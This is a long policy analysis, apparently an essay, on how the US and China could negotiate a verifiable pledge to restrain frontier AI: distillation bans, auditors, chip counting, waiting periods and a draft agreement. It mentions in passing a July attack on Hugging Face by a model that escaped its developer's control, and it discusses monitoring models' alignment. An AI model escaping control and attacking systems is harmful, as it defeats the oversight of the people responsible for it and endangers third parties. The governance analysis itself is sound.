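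The standard of equivalence measures what each side gives up, so ending distillation would count as a Chinese concession. Many Americans would find this outrageous, because if Chinese companies are stealing, they should stop without getting anything in return. That is a reasonable view of who is in the right. But Washington can't easily maintain both that Chinese developers depend on distillation and that they would lose nothing by ending it. If it wants Beijing to police Chinese companies, it is asking for restraint that American companies have so far failed to impose through their own defences.

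China should get more credit for promising to stop large-scale distillation the more often Anthropic's defences against it fail. If Anthropic could block nearly all of it by itself, the promise would add little.

Beijing, for its part, can't ask for credit for stopping something it denies doing. A mutual ban on distillation would get around this. China's Commerce Ministry claims that American companies distil Chinese models, and whether or not this matters much in practice, the claim gives both governments a reason to agree to the same ban. The United States could then make its matching concession in another part of the pledge, without either government having to say what the concession was for.

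## Binding developers in two political systems and checking compliance

Governments would sign a reciprocal pledge, but companies would have to carry out most of it. The pledge's value to each side depends on what the other government can make its developers do, and on whether anyone abroad would find out if they didn't comply.

### What Beijing can order

China's best-known regulatory tool is registration. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The assessment largely covers content, especially political content. A company that trains a model without offering it to the Chinese public is exempt. Registration therefore lets officials delay a launch but gives them little information about what a laboratory is training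 or how it uses an unreleased model, which they would need to enforce a limit on recursive self-improvement.

Beijing's other powers go much further. In November 2020 regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to begin. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company DiDi listed in New York, they opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove its app. A state-backed fund owns 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and can appoint a director. Communist Party rules call for a party branch in any company with at least three party members. State banks and funds finance much of the chip industry, and the government decides which foreign chips companies may import, as it did with the H200. Beijing can use these powers without a new AI law, and a developer that defied a clear order from the national leadership would probably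 not stay in business long.

The order has to be clear, though, and local officials have to carry it out. The nearest precedent is Beijing's 2021 crackdown on Bitcoin mining, another industry that runs on racks of chips. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell to zero in July and August, then rose to about 22 percent in September, which suggests that many miners had hidden instead of stopping. In 2023 a court sentenced Xiao Yi, a former party secretary of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, to life in prison for bribery and for abuses of power that included supporting a mining company. Chinese cities compete for AI companies with land, cheap power and subsidised computing, so a mayor might have similar reasons to overlook a data centre that Beijing had ordered shut down.

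Friedman argues that a government can be very capable at one task and weak at another. China is good at financing infrastructure, directing firms and allocating land and power. It is much less suited to independent auditing, truthful disclosure of military-linked work, or limiting the Party's own discretion. A pledge would require both sets of abilities. Beijing could probably stop DeepSeek's next training run within a day, but proving to Washington that it had done so would be much harder.

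### What Washington can order

American developers are easier to observe than Chinese ones, but the US government has less power to command them. Friedman lists some of the reasons its power is limited: companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, courts hear property and constitutional claims, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. So far the government has relied mainly on companies' voluntary agreement.

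On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an external auditor check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirement.

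The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies and the White House task force agreed on some:

- **31 December 2026:** form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- **31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards in place. The companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then too, in the White House wording quoted by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

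None of these dates had arrived by 6 December. That day, Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord doesn't limit how much compute a company uses, how capable its models become or how fast it builds them, so it contains no restraint for China to match. It could still be useful, because auditors would already be in place if a later agreement set measurable limits. But only six companies signed it, and Amazon wasn't one of them. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force formally adopted its charter in October. The Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force, so Beijing might not find its assurances very comforting. Trump also didn't present the accord as a step towards a deal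 with China. The Star (2026) reported the announcement under the headline *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*.

A second voluntary arrangement is largely secret. Trump's order of 2 June required a framework for reviewing advanced models by 1 August, and officials finished it on time, according to Semafor. The White House then went through it with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Goryachev (2026) reports in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* that companies may submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release, and that the threshold is classified. The Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing system, and noted in September that people had sued to make the government publish the framework. If that description is right, the United States restrains its companies more than it admits, but it can't expect China to give it credit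 for unpublished rules.

The US government's strongest existing power is over exports. The June order that took Fable and Mythos off the market was legally binding, and it shows that a president can act against an American developer without waiting for Congress. But export law covers transfers to foreigners, such as selling a model abroad, and gives the government no obvious authority to stop a company from training one in the United States.

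An executive order can do a little more while it lasts. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, roughly the declaration a reciprocal pledge would need. Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025, less than 15 months later. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) mentions several Biden-era directives revoked that month, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now lists the 2023 order as defunct.

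Congress could supply the missing authority but hasn't. Three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI were circulating there in early December 2026, according to Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to providing the authority a reciprocal pledge requires, because it would let the government demand limits on how fast capabilities grow. It is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

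Even popular bills can move slowly through Congress. A proposal to extend export controls to chips that Chinese companies rent remotely passed the House by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, then waited in the Senate. An American negotiator would take a considerable risk by promising a statute within six months.

### China's two conditions for talks

The account Yuyuan Tantian set out China's two conditions on 30 August, in a post titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), a Bloomberg story, notes that the account often signals official thinking. The first condition was that all the parties together draw a line between real security threats and mere competition. The second was proof that American rules bind American companies equally.

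A shared definition of a security threat would make a pledge much easier to draft, because it would settle what the limits are for. But many things are both security and commercial matters. A model that finds flaws in software is both a product and a weapon, and Washington sees American chip controls as a security measure while Beijing sees them as an economic one. The Center for American Progress suggests starting with a narrow definition and widening it later. For example, a definition that covered only models that escape their developers' control would include July's attack on Hugging Face but not a Chinese company's growing market share. The chip controls would remain in dispute, but that needn't delay agreement on everything else.

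The demand for proof is easier to test because the post was specific. It asked whether the United States should investigate its own companies, make them disclose how their "identification mechanisms" work, and have third parties audit those mechanisms before asking China to restrict its models. The Center for American Progress seems generous in thinking that the United States has already mostly met this demand.

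State attorneys general have opened investigations into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and some members of Congress have asked for hearings. In September it was unclear whether the federal government was investigating.

A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, but the federal framework is secret.

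The six companies have promised to hire auditors this month, but no law yet requires them to. An Illinois law that takes effect in January 2027 will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028.

American rules bind American companies, but many of the relevant ones come from individual states, and the audits will be voluntary for another year. A federal law that required audits and the publication of their results would meet China's demand much better than the accord does.

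China doesn't clearly pass its own test either. Its registration rules don't require independent audits of unreleased models, and DeepSeek uses a committee of its own staff to review its releases. If both governments accepted the same audit requirement, each could say the other had conceded the point.

The post also made the broader complaint that American proposals for control were an attempt to make China accept "an order partly defined by American companies", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle. Audits would only partly answer this complaint, because under the accord an American company hires its own auditor, and a Chinese official would be right to ask who decided what the auditor checks.

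### Military and government projects

Americans similarly worry that Beijing could enforce a pause on Alibaba and DeepSeek, show the idle servers to journalists, and leave a military project running elsewhere. Chinese policy integrates civilian and military industry, so an outsider may be unable to tell whether a data centre serves civilian or military customers. The Party would also judge its own exemption, with no independent court or opposition party to object.

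China could ask the same question about the United States. The 2025 American AI Action Plan, as Chiang outlines it, includes high-security data centres for the military and intelligence agencies. The White House accord applies to companies, so it wouldn't cover a model that an agency trained for itself. *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* reports that in February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic remove Claude's safeguards to allow unrestricted military use, and that Trump barred the company from federal contracts within days. If the Pentagon wants fewer safeguards on the models it buys, it might well want an exemption from a pause too.

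Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows one difference between the two systems. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon in public, and anyone in Beijing could read about it the same week. A Chinese company in a similar dispute with the army would be unlikely to publicise it. But this openness covers only companies with something to lose, and doesn't extend to classified work that the company and the government both want to keep quiet.

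A pledge that exempted military projects would be nearly worthless, since each side would assume that the other had moved its best researchers there, but neither would sign one that opened every military site to foreign inspectors. A possible compromise is to count military chips towards the national total and let each country keep a small number, say 50,000 H100-equivalents, at sites closed to inspectors. At the power draw of OpenAI's chips, that many would need about 56 megawatts, so outsiders could check the size of a closed site from its power supply without knowing what was inside. The allowance would be 2.5 percent of China's compute and 0.3 percent of America's, which gives China the better terms. Washington might still accept them, because it would then know the most compute that Beijing could close to inspectors without breaking the agreement.

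### How a promise can end

| Promise | Who can end it | How fast | How the other country would find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | The company's board or chief executive | The same day | From an announcement, a leak or an outside evaluator who is free to publish |
| Executive order | The president or any successor | The same day | Usually from the published text, though classified parts can change unseen |
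| Statute | Congress and the president together, or a court | Usually months or years | From public votes and judgments |
| Party directive | The Party leadership | The same day | Perhaps only from what companies do next |

An executive order and a party directive are equally easy to revoke, but Washington normally has to publish the change. The order is also vulnerable in January 2029, when a new president will take office and could revoke it the same day. A directive from Xi has no such date, but an American official who had never seen its text couldn't be sure that it was still in force or had ever said what Beijing claimed.

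The statute looks by far the strongest, but a president can decline to enforce it. A 2024 law required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business by January 2025 or lose access to American app stores. Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement for about a year, until a sale went through. Chinese officials know that case well, and because the law targeted a Chinese company, they could reasonably expect a president to be even more patient with an American one.

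The pledge should therefore require each government to put its commitments into a published rule with penalties before any limit starts, and to give notice, perhaps 60 days, before changing that rule. China could use a regulation from the State Council, its cabinet, but the United States would need a statute if the pledge was to limit training. Congress could make the American limit apply only while the president certified that China was enforcing its own. That condition would win votes in Congress, but Beijing would dislike letting an American president end the bargain by withholding the certification.

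Company pledges have some use at the start because they are the quickest to make. Next week, Anthropic and Moonshot could each promise a 30-day waiting period. But neither government could rely on these promises for long, since a company can withdraw its pledge under pressure from investors or a domestic rival, and a rival that never signed can take the company's customers while it keeps the pledge.

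### What outsiders can see

Analysts can use satellite images to find a large data centre by its size, cooling equipment and power lines, and to estimate how much electricity it uses. The images won't show whether the chips are training a model or running one for customers. Planning permits, utility filings and reports to investors often provide much of the same information about American sites before construction is finished, whereas a satellite image may be the first evidence that a Chinese site exists.

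Washington also has an advantage in chip records. Nvidia is an American company and most of its chips come from Taiwan, so American officials can trace most of the chips sold legally to either country. Beijing has the records of Huawei's production, and Washington would have to rely largely on Beijing for those figures. For the American total, Beijing would depend largely on American companies and their suppliers. Neither set of records helps much with smuggled chips.

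Inspectors could fill many of these gaps by visiting data centres, reading serial numbers and, with the right equipment, checking what the chips are doing. These visits would put the more secretive country at a disadvantage, because they would reveal more that the other side didn't already know. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. The Soviet Union refused, calling the idea espionage. The objection had some merit, since American bases were already fairly easy to find and the Soviet Union would have revealed far more than it learned.

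China would be in a similar position with data centres. An American inspector might learn which dealers supplied restricted chips, how well Huawei's hardware works and which ministries use it. The United States would have more to lose in the laboratories, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret much of what Chinese developers publish. A Chinese inspector who spent a month at Anthropic could bring home ideas worth several months of research. Identical inspection rights would thus hurt China more in data centres and the United States more in laboratories, which gives the two sides something to trade.

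A treaty can also limit what inspectors see. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one at Magna, Utah. They monitored what left the plants but had no general right to walk through them. The AI equivalent would be to count the chips entering a data centre and record how they are used, without reading the code. This would help check compliance with a limit on compute, but would do little to check a waiting period, which depends on which model the researchers are using.

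Embedded evaluators could check a waiting period because they work inside the company. Amodei now includes them among five principles for a federal law. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements with four outside organisations, and it can also ask them to delay publication.

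Beijing can read the published reports on American companies, but Washington gets nothing comparable from a Chinese laboratory. Even so, the reports might not persuade Beijing of much, because Americans write them and parts are redacted. Beijing would want some say in who the evaluators are and what they look for. American security officials would object strongly to Chinese nationals inside Anthropic, so the most likely compromise is a team from countries that both governments accept, with the same access to the leading laboratories on each side.

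That team would be taking a personal risk in China. In March 2023 police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American corporate investigations firm, and detained five Chinese employees. A month later China broadened its anti-espionage law. Evaluators reporting on unreleased Chinese models would need written immunity from both governments, and would probably want to see it tested before they wrote anything unwelcome.

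### The chips nobody finds

The AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that only a few companies design these chips and a few factories make them. Most of the chips then go to data centres too large to hide easily, and customer records should lead to most of the rest. Under the plan, both countries would move the traced chips to licensed sites that the other could inspect, and auditors at the factories would track new chips.

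The table below applies the missing 1.5 percent to each country's chip stock. The last row assumes that the chips run at 40 percent of their maximum speed.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Total stock, in H100-equivalents | 15 million | 2 million |
| Hidden 1.5 percent | 225,000 | 30,000 |
| Hidden chips as a share of the other side's total | 11 percent | 0.2 percent |
| Power needed at OpenAI's rate | 250 megawatts | 34 megawatts |
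| Time to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations | 13 days | 97 days |

Accounting for an equal percentage of each country's chips therefore leaves the leader with far more hidden compute. Inspectors would have to account for 99.8 percent of American chips to limit the United States to the same 30,000 hidden chips as China. Beijing could reasonably ask for that, though the larger American stock would also be harder to hide. A secret 250-megawatt site would be conspicuous, whereas China could spread 34 megawatts over ten ordinary-looking buildings.

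China's hidden chips could be enough to matter, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less compute than the 97-day run in the table. Even so, the AI Futures Project calculates that a project with 1.5 percent of China's compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Both can be true because a developer needs far more compute for experiments than for one final run, and a secret project would have very little for its research. It might match an existing model long before it could produce a much better one.

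The decade also depends on how good the hidden project's methods are. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a project with the latest methods could do with 30,000 chips after two years what would have taken 270,000 at the start. Stolen or published research would therefore help the project in the same way as extra chips.

The 98.5 percent figure is a weaker point. Customer records are good for finding chips sold honestly, but to leave only 30,000 hidden in China, inspectors would have to find every legal chip and more than 95 percent of the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in Epoch's median estimate. They also wouldn't know when to stop looking. If they found 630,000, they might think they had nearly finished, but if the top of Epoch's range is correct, almost a million more would still be missing.

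Much of the equipment for checking what declared chips are doing doesn't exist yet. Astral Codex Ten expects developing it to take one to two years. Friedman notes that the AI Futures Project's own assessment describes core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Friedman also argues, correctly, that such a system could not work without trust, because each side would still have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. Arms control treaties have worked despite much the same problem. They required enough evidence to catch a violation before it became decisive, rather than certainty.

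Stricter limits on AI research require a more accurate count of chips. Under a 15 percent research cap, China could openly use 300,000 H100-equivalents for research, and 30,000 hidden ones would add a tenth to that. Under a ban on all AI research, those 30,000 would be the only Chinese chips used for it, and China could use them to try to overtake the United States while American research was halted. For now, the two governments could therefore check a moderate cap much more safely than a complete ban.

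## Assembling and testing a reciprocal pledge

No single limit on chips, models or open release is fair to both countries. A waiting period mostly slows American research, a limit on open weights mostly takes users from Chinese companies, and a ban on distillation mostly slows China. But negotiators can combine these limits and add benefits from outside AI to make up the remaining difference.

### What each side can offer

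| Who gives | Concession | What the giver loses | Why the other side wants it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Wait before new models do AI research | Research speed | It slows self-improvement that Beijing can't see |
| United States | Chips or rented compute | Part of its compute lead | Chinese developers are short of chips |
| United States | No new chip controls | A means of pressure | Chinese companies can plan ahead |
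| China | Hold back the weights of its best models | Users, influence and outside hosting | Dangerous models stay off public websites |
| China | Police large-scale distillation | Some speed in catching up | It protects American research and revenue |
| China | Steady exports of critical minerals | A means of pressure | American factories depend on them |

The minerals give China more bargaining power than it may seem. According to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), China controls about 70 percent of the world's supply of rare earths, which go into magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. *Strategic Stalemates* (Liu and Lee, 2026) describes how Beijing answered American chip controls with its own curbs on critical minerals. Tariff relief is probably worth less to China than it used to be, because China now depends less on the American market (ChinaFile, *Chips and Soybeans*).

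The two governments have already traded concessions of different kinds. In October 2025 the United States suspended a rule that extended its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies, and China suspended new controls on rare earths. Neither had to put a value on the other's measure. TBPN Digest (2025) summarizes an interview with Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who thought the resulting freeze helped China catch up more than it helped the United States.

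A *side payment*, a benefit outside the restraint itself, works only if it is worth more to the country that receives it than it costs the country that gives it. Suppose Washington would let its lead shrink by at most 1 month, while Beijing wants it to shrink by at least 3. Let *v* be the value of a side payment to China and *c* its cost to the United States, both in months of lead. Beijing will now settle for 3 − *v*, and Washington will offer up to 1 − *c*. They can agree if

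3 − *v* ≤ 1 − *c*, which simplifies to *v* − *c* ≥ 2

A payment is just enough if China gains the equivalent of 2.5 months and the United States loses the equivalent of half a month. If the loss equals the gain, a payment of any size achieves nothing.

Large chip sales do badly on this test, because Washington least wants to sell the chips that help China catch up. Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites an estimate that without restrictions China would buy more than 2 million chips in a year, which would cut the American compute advantage from over 10 times to between 1.2 and 5 times. Selling a couple of hundred thousand chips would leave most of the advantage intact.

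Washington could control how many chips are sold to China. According to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, the January 2026 rules capped China's H200 purchases at half the number Nvidia sells in the United States. But American companies are moving to newer chips, so a quota tied to their H200 purchases would shrink just as China came to rely on it. Beijing might not want many H200s anyway, since it has restricted imports of them.

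Rented compute may be a better payment, because the United States can switch off a rented chip if the pledge fails.

Washington could also offer, in return, to let American and allied servicing of the chipmaking machines in Chinese factories continue. In *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, Chiu (2026) argues that this servicing is speeding up China's development of its own lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. A promise to continue it would therefore be valuable to Beijing, but Washington couldn't take back what Chinese engineers had learned.

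### Plan A and its critics

| Proposal | What happens to the American lead | What China gets |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | It disappears | American algorithms and an equal ceiling |
| Throttling for pacing | It shrinks with a deal and grows without one | Relief from tighter controls |
| Three-month interim deal | It hardly changes | A part in negotiating the lasting deal |
| Amodei's plan | It stays or grows | Cooperation on safety |

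Plan A goes furthest towards equality. The AI Futures Project published it in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China declare their chips and stop new training runs while they negotiate. They put new and existing chips under joint inspection. Companies have to publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models, but they keep the weights private.

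From the early 2030s, both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they pause when AIs are about as capable as the most brilliant people, and use those AIs to work on making stronger ones safe. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

China accepts because it shares American fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. But a tie in AI wouldn't guarantee a tie in anything else. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of American and Chinese economies that start out equal but grow by 150 and 100 percent a year, respectively. After ten years, the American economy would be nine times as large as the Chinese one. Plan A therefore also confines the fastest AI-driven growth to zones that both countries monitor.

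China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its new ones in Mongolia, to discourage either country from leaving the deal. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips before the other could seize them. Friedman answers that valuable, exposed data centres would tempt each side to strike first in a crisis, and that Canada and Mongolia might object to hosting them.

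Friedman's larger criticism is that Plan A assumes the political agreement it needs, since terms that attract either government are likely to put off the other. Inspectors can check whether a country is keeping its promise, but they can't give it a reason to continue as its power grows. Chinese leaders might understand the dangers of AI and still prefer weaker AI that they control.

Plan A is not very hopeful either. It was written by people who individually put its chance of happening at 3 to 15 percent, according to Friedman, and it estimates a 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. If that risk were the same every year, it would be about 6 percent a year, and a one-year pledge would be fairly safe from collapse. But the first year of a real agreement might well be the most dangerous.

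Astral Codex Ten defends Plan A partly by arguing that AI would create enough wealth to satisfy everyone. That is a good answer for a government that wants to be rich, but a poor one for a government that wants to be stronger than its rival. The plan is also meant as a standard for other proposals to beat, and few of them are as clear about where they would end.

American politics may be more open to change than Friedman's argument suggests. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. A public that wants to slow down might accept a smaller lead over China, particularly after a frightening accident.

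Friedman is more convincing about where to begin. The essay's alternative starts with narrow duties, limited inspections, concessions that either side can reverse, and notice periods for withdrawal. Plan A would then be a distant possibility rather than the first agreement.

### Trading throttling for pacing

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) argue that China won't accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be prepared to threaten *throttling*, or holding back Chinese AI, to get a deal that restrains both countries. In the bargaining example above, a credible threat would lead Beijing to demand less than 3 months, because refusing a deal would leave it further behind.

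The chip rule that Washington issued in November shows what throttling can involve. According to Rhodium Group, it restricts Chinese companies' rental of chips overseas, adds licence requirements for five countries where chips are often diverted, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Rhodium's projection of a 12-fold American advantage in 2027 assumes that such controls are strictly enforced.

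But the United States imposed the rule three days before the Shenzhen summit without publicly offering to lift it in exchange for restraint. Beijing had little to gain by slowing down in response, and Washington changes policy so often that any such offer would be hard to believe.

China Focus applies a test from William Norris, a scholar of economic statecraft. Economic pressure works when the target needs the trade more than the country applying the pressure, when the target can't buy the goods elsewhere, and when the demand is small enough for the target to accept. China Focus argues that a decade of American tariffs and export controls met none of these conditions.

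Throttling for pacing would do somewhat better. China can retaliate by restricting minerals, so each country depends on the other. It can't yet replace Nvidia, which makes more than 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. A demand that both countries slow down is also easier for China to accept than a demand that it stay behind forever. The threat of throttling will probably weaken as Chinese factories improve. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership.

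Goldstein and Salib's earlier paper, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), suggests another difficulty. It describes a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent ten miles away, may reasonably run, but two runners at the starting line should cancel the race. Goldstein and Salib add that if each step ahead is worth more than the last, the side that is already winning has good reason to race harder. Throttling would make Beijing more interested in a deal, but it could make Washington lose interest by widening the American lead.

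The 2025 essay proposed a joint laboratory with two chief executives, one American and one Chinese, in which the countries would have equal control and receive equal shares of the tax revenue. The laboratory would give both countries the best models at the same time, so neither would have to judge whether the other's delay was long enough. Each would still need to know that the other was not secretly running a better laboratory.

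### Starting with three months

The analyst who estimated that China would need 10 to 14 months to catch up if the United States stopped advancing also has a plan for a crisis, in which an alarmed president would have perhaps two to four weeks to arrange a first deal lasting about three months. The analyst expects the negotiations to resemble the thirteen days of the Cuban Missile Crisis more than those for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took three years to negotiate and another two to enter into force.

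The interim deal would restrict the few data centres large enough to train a model capable of recursive self-improvement. Governments would use spies, satellites and inspections to check compliance, because they wouldn't have time to learn to trust new technology. American companies would sign a voluntary charter and check one another. Meanwhile, both governments would spend heavily on better inspection methods and negotiate a lasting agreement.

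A short deal reduces the harm from misjudging the gap. If China refused and the United States stopped anyway, China, moving at 60 percent of its former speed, would gain about 1.8 months. A 6-month U.S. lead would fall to 4.2 months, and a 4-month lead to 2.2.

The first deal's weak point is its expiry after 90 days. If the two governments have agreed on nothing else by then, their developers will restart with three months of accumulated ideas, and each government will know more about where the other keeps its chips. The first deal should therefore set a date, well before the limits expire, for deciding on the second.

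### Keeping the export controls

Amodei's plan asks for Chinese cooperation without offering to relax the chip controls. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported on 7 December that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. This position is more open to a pause than the one in his November essay.

China's Commerce Ministry called the September essay proof that the United States was "pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted to restrict China's chips, computing and models while asking for its cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

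Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make its argument wrong. If a wider lead would let American developers be more careful, both countries might be safer. But the plan works as an exchange only if China fears the technology enough to accept a worse position in return for safety. Of the four proposals, this is the one China would find hardest to sign, though it is the easiest to defend in Washington.

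### An illustrative pledge

The following draft is illustrative, and neither government has proposed it. It combines an American limit on internal use with a Chinese limit on open release, and uses chips as the side payment.

| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 30 November 2026. Within 30 days of signing, each country declares the chips its developers used on that date and each developer's best model. Smuggled chips carry no penalty if China declares them in time. |
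| Waiting period | After finishing a model better than its own previous best, a developer waits 60 days before using it for AI research or selling it. |
| Distillation | No developer covertly distils the other country's models on a large scale. |
| Open weights | No developer publishes the weights of a model stronger than the best open-weight model on the baseline date. |
| Side payments | The United States lets China buy 250,000 H100-equivalents after each three months without a serious breach, and adds no new chip controls. China adds no new mineral controls. |
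| Trigger | The limits start on the same day in both countries, once both declarations are in and evaluators whom both governments accept are working in every named laboratory. |
| Order of steps | Company promises and government orders are enough for the first three months. The next nine months require a published law or regulation with penalties in each country. |
| Review | Every three months, the parties recount chips, retest the best models and estimate the lead again. |
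| Breach | The accused side has 14 days to explain and correct a breach. The other may then suspend its matching duty until the breach ends. Publishing banned weights or hiding a model permanently cancels the next chip sale. |
| Exit | The pledge ends after 12 months unless both countries renew it. Either may leave on 30 days' notice, and the limits continue during the notice period. |

The three-month stage is an exception to the rule that each government should publish binding commitments before any limit starts, because waiting for Congress might take the whole year. If Congress missed the deadline, the pledge would lapse, and China would have received at most one lot of chips.

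The breach clause has a separate penalty for publishing weights. If a Chinese company uses a new model on day 20, letting American companies do the same is a fair response. But if the company publishes the weights, American companies gain little from permission to publish theirs, so Washington needs another penalty.

### Testing the draft against each standard

Some assumptions are necessary to calculate the effect on the lead. Suppose the lead is 6 months and the waiting period delays the United States by 2 months over the year, in line with the AI Futures Project's estimate for waits of 60 to 90 days. Suppose it delays China by only 1 month, because Chinese models are less useful for research. If stopping covert distillation slows China to 90 percent of its former speed, China loses another 1.2 months. (Nobody has measured the last two effects.) The new lead is then

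6 + (1 + 1.2) − 2 = 6.2 months

On the same assumptions, a 4-month lead would become 4.2 months and a 7-month lead would become 7.2. These figures leave out the chips, because there is no reliable way to convert chips into months of lead.

| Standard | Result of the draft | Side it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Equal absolute cuts | Neither gives up chips, and China gains 1 million | China |
| Equal proportional cuts | The ratio of 15 million to 2 million falls from 7.5 to 5, if neither side adds other chips | China |
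| Equal ceilings | The only common ceiling is on open weights, and it mainly binds Chinese developers | United States |
| Equal delay | The United States loses 2 months and China 2.2 | United States, because the lead remains |
| Equal cost | American companies sell new models later, and Chinese companies lose users and hosting | Whichever side's estimate prevails |
| Differentiated duties with a grace period | Both countries start on the same day | United States |

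The chip sales would also bring money to the United States. A million chips at about $31,000 each would sell for about $31 billion, and a 25 percent tariff would bring the government nearly $8 billion. An American negotiator would probably not mention this income when describing what the country had given up.

No version of the draft could pass all six tests, because equal delay would preserve the US lead and equal ceilings would let China close it. The negotiators would do better to ask whether each government could defend the terms at home. In this draft, Washington would have trouble defending the terms on chips, and Beijing would have trouble defending the 6.2 months.

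### The American objection

An American critic would say that the pledge gives China permanent goods in exchange for temporary promises. After a year, Beijing could refuse to renew the pledge, keep a million chips, and use them to catch up. Jenkins (2026), in *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity*, makes the underlying complaint that Washington can't claim to be winning while "handing your competitor the tools to catch up". Atkinson (2026), in *Trump Should Judge Every Deal With China by One Question*, would ask whether the deal strengthens the Chinese industries that matter most to national power, as a million advanced chips clearly would.

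The side-payment clause could therefore read:

*After each three months without a serious breach, the United States allows Chinese developers to rent a further 250,000 H100-equivalents outside mainland China, solely to serve customers. China may buy these chips after twelve months without a serious breach, if both countries renew the pledge.*

If China broke the pledge in month 10, American cloud companies could switch off the 750,000 chips it was renting. Chinese developers could use the chips when they need them most, because they would have just lost their outside hosts to the limit on open weights. The United States would have to write an exception to its November rule on rented compute.

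The revision leaves two problems. A Chinese company that moved its customers to rented chips could then use its own chips for research, so the reviews should check whether its research compute has grown. Beijing would also dislike depending on American cloud companies, although the chance to own the chips after a year gives it a reason to accept this.

### The Chinese objection

A Chinese critic would object that after a year of compliance, China would be 6.2 months behind instead of 6, and Washington would call the result equal restraint. The American compute advantage would still be large, and the best American models would still be doing AI research when their 60 days were up. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* reports that when an American columnist mentioned US-Soviet nuclear coordination at a meeting in Beijing, the reply was, "That did not end well for the Soviet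 Union." alesziegler, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks China might accept an equal ceiling but sees no good reason for it to accept a subordinate position.

The waiting-period clause could therefore read:

*After finishing a model better than the other country's best model, a developer waits 60 days before using it for AI research or selling it.*

Chinese developers would not have to wait while they were behind, so China would lose only the 1.2 months from ending covert distillation. The American lead would shrink from 6 months to 5.2 (6 + 1.2 − 2), a loss of 0.8 months that a leader worried about its own models might accept. The comparison is with the other country's best model rather than the world's best, because otherwise the second-best American company could continue while the best one had to wait.

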